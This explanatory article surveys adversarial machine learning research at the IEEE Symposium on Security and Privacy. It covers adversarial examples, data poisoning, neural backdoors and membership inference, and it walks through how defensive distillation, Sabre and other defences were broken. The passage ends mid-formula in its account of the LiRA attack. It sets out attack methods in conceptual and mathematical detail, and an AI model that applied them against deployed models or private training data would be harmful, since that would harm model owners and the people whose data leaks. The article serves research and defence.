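# Eight researchers who shaped adversarial machine learning at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy

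## The eight researchers and their papers at the Symposium

Adversarial machine learning is the branch of computer security that studies attacks on machine learning models and defenses against them. An attacker could fool a model, corrupt it during training, or recover its training data. Researchers in the field publish mostly at conferences, a handful of which are especially respected. In computer science, a reviewed conference paper counts for about as much as a journal article does in other fields.

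The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (the Symposium) has met every year since 1980. The 47th meeting took place in San Francisco from 18 to 20 May 2026, followed by a day of workshops. IEEE, which organises the series, calls it the "premier forum" for computer security and electronic privacy. Almost everyone in the field would count it among the top four security conferences, along with USENIX Security, ACM CCS and NDSS. The leading machine learning conferences are ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR.

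Nicholas Carlini, David Wagner, Nicolas Papernot, Patrick McDaniel, Vitaly Shmatikov, Reza Shokri, Florian Tramèr and Matthew Jagielski have repeatedly published machine learning papers at the Symposium since 2016. These papers deal mostly with three kinds of attack.

### Attacks on inputs, on training data and on privacy

Some notation helps distinguish the attacks. A training procedure takes a set of records D and produces a model f. The model takes an input x, such as a photograph, and returns an answer f(x), such as a label.

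An attack on inputs doesn't change the model. The attacker starts with an input x that the model f classifies correctly and searches within a small distance of x for an adversarial example, an input x′ that f misclassifies. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a stop sign so slightly that a person wouldn't notice, but a classifier could then label it a speed limit sign.

Data poisoning happens earlier. The attacker changes or adds some of the records in D, so the same training procedure yields a different model. Suppose an operator retrains a spam filter every week on mail that users have sorted. A spammer can open a few hundred accounts, mark his own advertisements as wanted mail, and wait for the next retraining.

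An attacker who can use a model, or has a copy of it, can try to learn about its training data without changing anything. The simplest such attack is membership inference, which aims to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital has trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who can establish that a neighbour's record was in the training data has learned the neighbour's diagnosis.

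How much the attacker knows about the model matters in each case. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send queries and read the outputs.

### The field before 2014

Researchers had described attacks on inputs and on training data, mostly at other venues, well before any of the eight published on them at the Symposium. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, which Marco Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley presented at AsiaCCS in 2006, classified attacks by whether they influence training or only probe a finished model, and by whether the attacker wants one particular error or errors in general. At ICML in 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov presented a method for computing poisoned training points against support vector machines, a standard type of classifier at the time. A year later, Biggio and colleagues published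 a method for evading a trained classifier by following its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the output most. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then found that deep neural networks had the same weakness to a surprising degree. Their paper, *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks*, appeared at ICLR in 2014 and introduced the name "adversarial examples".

The Symposium had also covered learning systems. In 2006 Roberto Perdisci and colleagues presented an attack there on software that learned to recognise network worms by collecting suspicious traffic and extracting a signature from it. They showed that a worm could make the signatures useless by sending out fake suspicious traffic of its own. This is data poisoning in the terms above, and it came ten years before the earliest paper in the table below. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson's *Outside the Closed World*,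 from the 2010 Symposium, is better known but less directly about attacks. Sommer and Paxson asked why so few operators used machine learning to detect intrusions when so many researchers had proposed it, and they blamed, among other things, the serious consequences of errors and the shortage of good training data.

The eight researchers joined a field that others had begun, even at the Symposium, and that already had its own vocabulary. They made adversarial machine learning a regular subject of the proceedings once deep learning had made it urgent. Their strongest claim to being first is in privacy, where Shokri and Shmatikov's 2017 paper brought membership inference to machine learning models.

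### Where the eight came from

The older members had long careers in other parts of security. Wagner is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his page on dblp, an open bibliography of computer science, lists 184 conference papers (under *David A. Wagner 0001*). He earlier worked on software security, cryptography and electronic voting, according to CITRIS, a University of California research institute. In 1995 he and Ian Goldberg found a flaw in the Netscape browser's encryption, according to a biography on doc.surf. At the Symposium in 2000, he, Dawn Song and Adrian Perrig presented a way for a server to search encrypted documents for a word without being able to read them. In 2001 he and Drew Dean presented an intrusion detector that worked out from a program's source code which requests the program could legitimately make to the operating system, and raised an alarm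 at any other.

In 2002, Wagner and Paolo Soto showed at CCS how an intruder could evade detectors of this general type by padding an attack with harmless requests until the whole sequence looked normal. In hindsight, this "mimicry attack" resembles later attacks on the inputs of machine learning models, because the attacker leaves the detector unchanged and searches for a version of his input that it will accept.

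Shmatikov began with the formal analysis of protocols. dblp's *Vitaly Shmatikov* page lists a Stanford thesis on the subject from 2000 and an earlier analysis of SSL 3.0, the protocol that then protected web traffic. He is better known for two Symposium papers with Arvind Narayanan on re-identifying people in "anonymous" data. The 2008 paper used film ratings that Netflix had released without names. Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that someone who knew a few of a subscriber's ratings and their approximate dates, even with some errors, could usually pick out that subscriber's full record. Their 2009 paper re-identified people in social networks from the pattern of their connections. Membership inference raises the same worry about models, that an outsider with a little background knowledge can trace a release containing no names back to individuals.

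Shokri also came from privacy research. His 2013 thesis at EPFL in Lausanne was about location privacy, and dblp's *Reza Shokri* page lists a 2011 Symposium paper, *Quantifying Location Privacy*, that he wrote with colleagues at EPFL. He was a researcher at Cornell before he joined the National University of Singapore, according to RSA Conference's *Reza Shokri* profile.

McDaniel worked on the security of phones, networks and operating systems. He taught at Pennsylvania State University until August 2022, when he moved to the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to his curriculum vitae, *Patrick Drew McDaniel*. He had two papers at the 2016 Symposium. One was the paper with Papernot on defending neural networks. The other surveyed the lessons of research on Android security and appears in *Items where Author is "McDaniel, Patrick"* (2025), a publication list from CISPA, a German security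 research centre. He continued to work on subjects besides machine learning, and dblp's *Patrick D. McDaniel* page lists work on cloud storage published in 2025.

Wagner supervised Carlini's doctorate at Berkeley, and McDaniel supervised Papernot's at Penn State. Neither student started with neural networks. The first two papers on dblp's *Nicholas Carlini* page, both from 2012 and co-written with Wagner, are about counting ballots and the security of browser extensions. In 2014 and 2015 Carlini and Wagner published attacks on defences against memory-corruption exploits, including *ROP is Still Dangerous: Breaking Modern Defenses*. They were already in the habit of trying to break published defences when they turned to defences for neural networks. The early entries on dblp's *Nicolas Papernot* page are about military networks and access to databases.

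Jagielski wrote about connected cars and internet protocols alongside his early machine learning papers. According to his home page, *Matthew Jagielski*, his advisers were Alina Oprea and Cristina Nita-Rotaru of Northeastern University. Both co-wrote his first Symposium paper, in 2018. Tramèr took his doctorate at Stanford under the cryptographer Dan Boneh and spent a year at Google Brain before starting his own group at ETH Zürich, according to Foresight Institute's profile, *Florian Tramer*. His 2021 thesis was on the security of machine learning.

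The researchers are linked by co-authorship as well as supervision. Shokri and Shmatikov published together on privacy-preserving deep learning in 2015, two years before their membership inference paper. Tramèr was writing with Papernot, McDaniel and Boneh by 2017. Carlini's 2017 Symposium paper broke the defence that Papernot had presented the year before, but by 2019 the two had co-authored a guide to testing such defences. In 2022 four of the eight, Tramèr, Shokri, Jagielski and Carlini, who came from separate academic lines, co-authored a CCS paper on poisoning a model so that it leaks more about its training data.

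### Papers in the main track

The table lists the eight researchers' papers on machine learning from the Symposium's main track. It therefore excludes some well-known work. Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper on fooling speech recognition appeared in a Symposium workshop, and Papernot and McDaniel's *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2016) appeared at the separate IEEE European Symposium. "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge", is the Symposium's label for survey papers.

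| Researcher | Papers | Year and short title | Record and its date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot | 7 | 2016 Distillation as a Defense; 2021 Machine Unlearning, SoK: The Faults in our ASRs, Adversary Instantiation, Proof-of-Learning; 2022 Bad Characters; 2025 Architectural Neural Backdoors | dblp, 18 February 2026 |
| Carlini | 6 | 2017 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks; 2021 Instance Encoding, Adversary Instantiation; 2022 Membership Inference From First Principles; 2024 Poisoning Web-Scale Datasets; 2025 SoK: Watermarking | dblp, 28 August 2025 |
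| Tramèr | at least 5 | 2021 Instance Encoding; 2022 Membership Inference From First Principles; 2023 SNAP; 2024 Poisoning Web-Scale Datasets; 2025 SoK: Watermarking | dblp, early 2025; last paper from Carlini's record |
| Shmatikov | 4 | 2017 Membership Inference Attacks; 2019 Unintended Feature Leakage; 2020 Humpty Dumpty; 2022 Spinning Language Models | dblp, 2 May 2025 |
| Jagielski | 3 | 2018 Manipulating Machine Learning; 2023 SNAP; 2024 Poisoning Web-Scale Datasets | dblp, early 2026 |
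| Shokri | 2 | 2017 Membership Inference Attacks; 2019 Comprehensive Privacy Analysis | dblp, 3 April 2025 |
| Wagner | at least 1 | 2017 Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks | Carlini's record |
| McDaniel | at least 1 | 2016 Distillation as a Defense | Papernot's record |

The rows add up to 29, but many papers appear more than once, and counting each joint paper once gives 19. This is a minimum because none of the records covers the 2026 proceedings, and those for Shokri and Shmatikov also predate the May 2025 meeting. For Wagner, dblp's BibTeX records show two papers in the 2020 workshops and none in the main track from 2021 to 2023.

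Whether a paper counts as machine learning is also partly a matter of judgement. Shmatikov co-wrote a 2011 Symposium paper, *"You Might Also Like"*, which showed how to infer a customer's purchases from changes in the recommendations that a shop displays to everyone. Such a recommender learns from customer records, so one could call this an attack on the privacy of training data, five years before the earliest paper in the table. Shokri's 2016 paper on generating artificial location traces is another doubtful case. Including both would bring the total to 21.

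Nine of the nineteen papers have at least two of the eight researchers as authors. Carlini and Tramèr share four, more than any other pair, while Shmatikov shares only one, the 2017 paper with Shokri. The younger researchers therefore share more papers. Before 2021, the only joint papers were that one and two by students and their supervisors, from 2016 and 2017.

Privacy is the most common subject on the list, despite the fame of adversarial examples. Six papers are mainly about leakage of training data, or about measuring and preventing it. Four concern attacks on inputs, including *Bad Characters*, in which Papernot and colleagues used invisible or look-alike characters to change how a language model processes text that looks unaltered to a person. Another four concern corrupted training. *SNAP* (2023), listed on the dblp pages for both Matthew Jagielski and Florian Tramèr, belongs under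 both privacy and corrupted training because the attacker poisons the training data to extract private properties of it.

The remaining four papers fit none of the three attacks neatly. *Machine Unlearning* is about removing a record's influence from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Proof-of-Learning* deals with how someone can prove that they did the work of training a model. The watermarking survey covers hidden marks in AI-generated content, and *Architectural Neural Backdoors* covers backdoors that an attacker builds into a network's design, which cleaning the data will not remove. Papernot is an author of three of these four papers, and without them he would not lead the table.

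### Awards from the Symposium

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper won the Symposium's best student paper award. The Symposium also gives test-of-time awards to papers that have held up for about a decade, and at least two of the eight researchers have received one. Shmatikov and Narayanan received theirs in 2019 for their 2008 work on the Netflix ratings, and Shokri and his co-authors received theirs in 2021 for *Quantifying Location Privacy*. Both awards were for privacy research that predates the winners' machine learning papers in the table. Shokri's work on the privacy risks of machine learning won him the 2018 Caspar Bowden Award, which is for research on privacy-enhancing technologies and is not a Symposium award.

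## Defensive distillation and the attack that broke it

In 2015 nobody had a good defence against adversarial examples. Existing defences either required a new network design or stopped only some attacks. Late that year Papernot, McDaniel and three colleagues posted *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which they presented at the 2016 Symposium. They reported that a change to the training procedure cut the success rate of a strong attack from about 95% to under 0.5%. A few months later, Carlini and Wagner showed that the defended network was about as easy to fool as an ordinary one, because the defence had disabled only the attacks that Papernot's team used to test it.

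### Training at a high temperature

A neural network classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities with a function called softmax. Defensive distillation uses a version of softmax with an extra constant T, the temperature. If zᵢ is the logit of class i, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where the sum runs over all classes. Ordinary networks use T = 1. A higher T pulls the probabilities closer together, and a very high T makes them almost equal.

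The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run this network on its own training images and record the probabilities as "soft labels". An untidy 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and put the second network into use.

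Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation as a way to compress a large network into a small one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used soft labels because they expected them to keep the second network from overfitting its training data. They also argued that, for given logits, a higher temperature T makes the output less sensitive to the input, because the derivative of each probability with respect to a pixel contains a factor of 1/T. They supposed that the network would stay insensitive after T went back to 1, since its weights don't change, but they said that this needed further formal analysis.

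They tested the defence on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked it with JSMA, their own method, which finds the input values that most influence the classification and changes up to 112 of them by a large amount. They took 100 images from each collection and tried to get each one classified as each of the nine wrong classes. Distillation at T = 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, and accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. They wrote that the defence "does not start an arms race", because the existing attacks were already close to optimal against any model and it wasn't clear how an attacker could adapt.

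### Why the attack stopped working

The argument from calculus applies to fixed logits, but a network trained at a high temperature learns larger ones. Suppose there are only two classes, "7" and "1", and the soft label for some image is 95% for "7". Softmax then depends only on the gap g between the two logits, and the probability of "7" is p = 1/(1 + exp(−g/T)). To output 95%, the network needs g/T = ln 19, so the gap must be about 2.94 at T = 1 and 294 at T = 100.

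When T is set back to 1 without changing the weights, the distilled network gives "1" a probability of about e⁻²⁹⁴, or roughly 10⁻¹²⁸. The slope of p with respect to g is p(1 − p)/T, which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the ordinary network and again about 10⁻¹²⁸ for the distilled one. Standard 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the slope to zero, and an attack that follows the gradient of the probabilities has no direction to follow.

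None of this makes the label harder to change. The network outputs "7" whenever g is positive, and dividing g by a temperature doesn't affect its sign, so any altered image that fools the network at T = 100 also fools it at T = 1.

Real networks behave much like the example. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits for each image and found an average total of 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. In the original paper's CIFAR-10 measurements, the average gradient was smaller than 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of 10,000 test images after distillation at T = 100, compared with 8 without it. Huge logits would produce gradients this small, though Papernot and colleagues took the measurements as evidence of a smoother model.

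### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner first broke defensive distillation in July 2016, in a short paper called *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They repaired JSMA by dividing the logits by T before applying softmax. In the example above, this brings the gap back to 2.94 and restores a usable slope. They also made two smaller changes. The resulting attack succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images against the distilled network and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded on only 86% against an ordinary network, though they noted that they had tuned it for distilled ones.

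A month later they posted a more general attack in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the paper they presented at the 2017 Symposium. The attacker starts with an image x, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and picks a wrong class t as the target. He then searches for a change δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), keeping every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

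The first term, ‖δ‖ₚ, is the size of the change. Carlini and Wagner built versions of the attack for three measures of size: L0, the number of pixels changed; L2, the ordinary straight-line distance; and L∞ or "max norm", the largest change to any one pixel. The second term measures how far the altered image x′ = x + δ is from being classified as t:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, so the inner expression is the largest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive when another class has a higher logit than the target. Once the target's logit leads by the constant κ, normally 0, f stops decreasing. The constant c sets how much fooling the network counts relative to keeping the change small, and the attacker searches for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds.

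The attack then runs gradient descent on the whole expression. Because f uses the logits directly, no softmax flattens the gradient. In the two-class example, distillation makes f start at 294 rather than 2.94 and makes its gradient 100 times larger, but a smaller c can offset this. The attacker doesn't need to know T. Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f. On MNIST, the best version needed changes about a fifth smaller than those needed with the cross-entropy loss that earlier attacks had used.

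The attack succeeded on every image they tested, under all three measures. The table gives the average change it needed when the target class was random. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they attacked an existing network and didn't test distillation.

| Network | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 16 | 1.76 | 0.16 |
| MNIST, distilled | 19 | 2.2 | 0.18 |
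| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 13 | 0.33 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 15 | 0.60 | 0.023 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 410 | 0.96 | 0.006 |

On ImageNet, they could get a picture classified under any label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel, which nobody could see. They concluded that distillation added almost no protection. That seems right for MNIST but slightly harsh for CIFAR-10, where distillation nearly doubled the L2 and L∞ changes an attack needed. Still, the L∞ change was only 0.023, or about six steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

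Papernot and colleagues had found that attacks failed more often as the temperature T rose. Carlini and Wagner retrained the MNIST network at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between T and the size of the change their L2 attack needed (the correlation was −0.05). They also fooled the distilled network without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network and raised κ until, at κ = 40, nearly all of the examples fooled the distilled network too.

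The fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction the gradient indicates, still failed against distilled networks after Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by T. They couldn't explain why.

### Papernot and McDaniel's replies

Five days after the first break, Papernot and McDaniel posted *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016). They reported that distillation at T = 100 cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on MNIST from 88.03% to under 1.5%. They didn't mention Carlini and Wagner, so only the timing suggests that the paper was a reply. The result is weak evidence of how well distillation resists better attacks.

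In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), they and other colleagues also bypassed the defence. They trained an undistilled substitute to imitate the distilled network, ran the fast gradient sign method on the substitute, and found that the resulting adversarial examples fooled the distilled network at every temperature they tried. They called the problem "gradient masking", in which the defence hides the gradient from the attacker but leaves the errors in place.

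Papernot and McDaniel responded in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017). They accepted that the defence "can now be evaded", citing both the substitute attack and Carlini and Wagner's, and proposed a new version that keeps T at 1 throughout. The first network processes each training image several times with some of its neurons switched off at random, and the variation in its logits measures its uncertainty. The second network has an additional "outlier" class and learns to assign more probability to it when the first network was uncertain.

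The new version was 97.28% accurate on MNIST, compared with 98.41% for an undefended network, and it recovered or flagged many adversarial examples that involved only small changes. An attack based on Carlini and Wagner's could still defeat it at some settings. Papernot and McDaniel tested only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

### A rejected paper

Carlini and Wagner planned to submit their paper to the AISec workshop, Carlini (2022) recalls in a blog post, *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*. The workshop postponed its deadline, so they tried the IEEE European Symposium instead. As he remembers it, one reviewer wrote a single sentence saying that it wasn't a computer security paper and belonged at a machine learning venue, and another found it uninteresting. In the final reviews, which he quotes, reviewers complained of "no real insights"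 and "limited novelty", and the conference rejected it.

The first objection is odd, since the European Symposium had published Papernot and McDaniel's paper on JSMA that same year. The main Symposium then accepted Carlini and Wagner's paper. According to Carlini, by 2022 it was the sixth most cited paper ever published at a computer security conference. He credits this mostly to luck in choosing the topic at the right time.

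Carlini is happiest with the paper's central message, that researchers should test defences with attacks built on gradient descent. But he thinks the attack was too complicated. It ran 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each of twenty values of c, and each of its refinements improved the result by only about 5%. Projected gradient descent, a simpler method that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues published soon afterwards, became the standard. Carlini also regrets ignoring the research from before 2014, which he hadn't read, and giving the impression that only small changes to pixels matter. Two of the paper's equations are also wrong, though the final attack doesn't use them.

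### Obfuscated gradients and adaptive attacks

Researchers began testing their defences against gradient descent, and new defences soon appeared that seemed to survive it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, ICML 2018) examined nine of them, all accepted at ICLR that year. Their developers claimed that each could withstand white-box attacks, but none came with a mathematical guarantee.

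Seven of the nine relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defence's design left the attacker without a useful gradient. Some defences included a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding. To attack these, Athalye and colleagues introduced BPDA, which runs the defence normally but substitutes a similar, smooth function when computing the gradient. For example, if a defence only cleans up an image, the attacker can compute the gradient as though the cleaning step did nothing. For defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. When a very long computation made the gradient vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in different variables.

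Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. The remaining two defences used adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. The stronger of the two, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031. That is poor for a classifier, but Athalye and colleagues couldn't push it below what Mądry's paper had claimed.

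They urged researchers to use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs for a particular defence after that defence is complete. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences whose creators had tried an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues took thirteen recent defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS and got around all of them, using only known techniques. They chose the thirteen before knowing which would fail, but chose them to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field. Many teams had tested their defence with an attack designed for an earlier one, without adapting it. Others had the attack optimise a quantity that didn't track success, so even a perfect search could have missed. Twelve of the thirteen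 teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each defence needs its own.

### The Sabre dispute

In 2024 the Symposium accepted a paper on a defence called Sabre. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5. In a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) explained why this is impossible.

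Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no pixel is more than 0.5 away from mid-grey. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.5 can therefore turn every test image the same solid grey. The model then can't tell the images apart, so with ten equally common classes it will be right at most 10% of the time. The ceiling is slightly higher on MNIST, whose classes aren't quite equal in size. This proof applies to any model and any defence, and a reviewer could have worked it out without running any code.

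Another result was suspicious. In one test, the defence was 83% accurate on normal images but 94% accurate under attack. The authors attributed this to the defence removing noise from its inputs. Carlini replied that, if so, leaving the images unchanged would have been a stronger attack than the one they used.

He then found a bug in their test code. It applied BPDA to a step that didn't need it, which gave the attack a bad gradient. When he changed that one line, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The authors said that their first code release had been incomplete and sent a new one, which added a rounding step that the paper hadn't described. The new code left out BPDA where the attack needed it, and another one-line change brought accuracy below the baseline's.

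The authors said they had omitted the extra step for lack of space and because it wasn't fundamental to the method. Carlini objected that if the step was necessary for security, the paper should have described it, and if it wasn't, adding it couldn't repair the defence. They also told him that CIFAR-10 needed a further adjustment. He wrote to them six times in six weeks and then to the conference's programme chairs, but he didn't get the details and went public on 6 May, two weeks before the meeting. The authors sent a third version later that month, and he broke it by disabling one line. This account of the correspondence comes from Carlini, but the grey-image argument doesn't depend on it.

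Carlini found a worse error in a defence from the 2023 Symposium. The paper reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when the attacker could change each pixel by 2.5, although a change of 1 is enough to replace any image with any other. By then he had broken more than thirty published defences, and he offered to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next defence at a top security conference before he did.

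### Where the problem stands

Adversarial training has improved since 2018. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones, shows that the newest robust models lose less accuracy on normal images than early ones did. They are still substantially less accurate than ordinary models, especially on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also resist only the kinds of small change their developers planned for.

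Much of the field has moved on to language models. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025), Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Carlini and Tramèr point out that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to images, and argue that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. An image classifier has one task, and a tester can check whether its label is right, whereas a general-purpose language model has no single task to secure. The Sabre case supports their worry about evaluation, since its reviewers missed an impossible number on one of the simplest problems in the field.

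Testing may at least take less work in future. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure whether language models can break published defences on their own. Their first agent broke 75% of the defences written as simple exercises but only 13% of those in researchers' original code. In a later version of the paper, they reported 87% and 37% for a group of agents working together. These results already weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably break more.

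## What a trained model reveals about its training data

Membership inference began in genetics. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues showed that anyone who had a person's genome could tell whether it was part of a pooled DNA sample, using only published statistics about the pool. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), presented at the 2017 Symposium, applied the idea to machine learning with an attack that needed only a model's answers to queries.

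### Shadow models

A classifier is usually more confident about records from its training data than about new ones. To exploit this, an attacker has to know how large the difference is, and he can't measure it on the target because he doesn't know which records were in its training data. Shokri and colleagues got around this by training imitations of the target, called shadow models, on data of their own. The attack has four steps:

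1. Collect data that resembles the target's and train several shadow models on it, using the same algorithm or the same commercial service as the target's owner.
2. Query each shadow model with its own training records and label the outputs "in". Query it with an equal number of other records and label those outputs "out". Each output is a full list of class probabilities.
3. Train a classifier to tell "in" outputs from "out" outputs, with a separate one for each class.
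4. Query the target with the record of interest and pass its output to this classifier.

They attacked neural networks they had trained themselves and models built with Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, two services that trained a model on a customer's data without revealing what kind of model it was. The data included 197,324 shopping records, each showing which of 600 products a customer had bought. It also included hospital stays in Texas, Foursquare check-ins in Bangkok, census records, and the image collections MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

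They tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. On models that sorted shoppers into 100 types, the attack's median precision across the types was 94% for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's with its default setting. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that really were members, though the paper's introduction calls these figures accuracy. The attack also found nearly all the members.

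An attacker without similar data can invent some. He starts with a random shopping record, changes a few products at a time, and keeps the changes that make the target more confident. This took an average of 156 queries per invented record. With invented records, the attack's precision against the Google model was still about 90%, but it found only about half of the members.

The results depended heavily on overfitting, the tendency of a model to do better on its training data than on new data. The table shows some of the Google-trained models.

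| Task | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, 2 classes | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Purchases, 2 classes | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases, 10 classes | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases, 50 classes | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases, 100 classes | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Hospital stays, 100 classes | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Overfitting only partly explains the leakage. One Amazon model had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than the Google model but leaked less. The number of classes also matters, because a longer list of probabilities gives the attacker more information.

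Hiding the probabilities helped only partly. When a purchase model returned only its top label, the attack's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, looked more attractive because a moderate amount raised the model's test accuracy from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy to 77%. A larger amount brought the attack's accuracy close to that of guessing but made the model less accurate than it had been without regularisation.

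### Leakage in shared training

Two papers at the 2019 Symposium considered attackers who can see more than a model's outputs. Both dealt with federated learning and similar schemes, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each party computes an update to the model's weights from its own records, and a server combines the updates.

In *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr began with a white-box attack on a finished model. Reading the outputs of the network's inner layers worked no better than reading its final answer. The gradient was more useful because training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each training record, which leaves the gradient of the error closer to zero for those records. On a publicly available CIFAR-100 network with 82% test accuracy, a black-box attack was right 54.5% of the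 time and the gradient attack 74.3%. On an older, more overfitted network, the gradient added only about half a percentage point. The attacker also had a big advantage, having already known 25,000 of the 50,000 training images and used them to train the attack.

In federated learning, the attacker sees many versions of the model and can change the shared weights to make it worse on one chosen record. If another party holds that record, its next round of training abruptly reduces the error. Otherwise, the error changes only gradually. A server that used this method while isolating one participant from the others was 87.3% accurate at detecting whether a record was in the training data.

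In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018), Melis, Song and colleagues found an even simpler leak in models that process text or locations. Such a model stores a row of weights for every word, and a batch of training text changes only the rows for words that occur in it. Anyone who sees the update can therefore tell which words the batch contained. With Foursquare check-ins, where places replace words, this identified members of a batch with 99% precision for batches of 100 records and 62% for batches of 2,000.

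Shmatikov and his co-authors were more interested in properties unrelated to the model's task. Suppose two parties train a model together to recognise gender, and one wants to know whether a certain person appears in the other's photographs. It computes model updates from photographs with and without that person, trains a classifier to tell the updates apart, and applies the classifier to the updates it receives. The attack could also show when the person entered and left the training data. In another test, the model only predicted review scores, but the attack inferred which kind of doctor people were reviewing.

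These attacks work best when few parties take part. On images, they weakened once there were more than about a dozen, but they could still identify many authors of online reviews among 30 participants. Sharing only some gradients, as Shokri and Shmatikov's own 2015 paper had proposed, didn't stop the leakage.

### The case against average accuracy

Developers of membership inference attacks mostly compared them by accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), including Tramèr, argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a 2022 Symposium paper, that attacks should instead be judged by how many members they identify while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member.

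In an example adapted from theirs, two attacks each classify 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members. Attack A identifies a tenth of each group correctly and with certainty, and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B has a 55% chance of being right on every record. Both are 55% accurate overall.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attacker can wrongly flag at most ten non-members. With attack A, the attacker can identify 1,000 members without a mistake, so the true-positive rate is at least 10%. Attack B flags 5,500 members and 4,500 non-members. To get down to ten mistakes, the attacker has to keep only one in 450 of the flagged records, chosen at random, which leaves about 12 members and a true-positive rate of 0.12%.

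Samuel Yeom and colleagues proposed flagging a record as a member of the training set whenever the model's loss, a measure of its error, is low. Lauren Watson and colleagues compared the loss with what is normal for that particular record. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks had accuracies of 59.4% and 59.1%, but at a 0.1% false-positive rate Yeom's found no members and Watson's found 1.3% of them. Low loss often means only that an image is easy to classify. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, only 48% were members, while the 1% with the highest loss were all non-members.

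### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues built their own attack, LiRA, around how hard each record is. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record in their training data and half without it. For each one he takes the probability p that it gives the correct label and converts it to a score

φ = ln( p / (1 − p) )

because these scores roughly follow a bell curve, which the probabilities don't. He fits one normal distribution to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the rest. Finally he computes the target's score and divides its density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution:

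Λ = N(φ; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(φ; μ_out, σ²_out)

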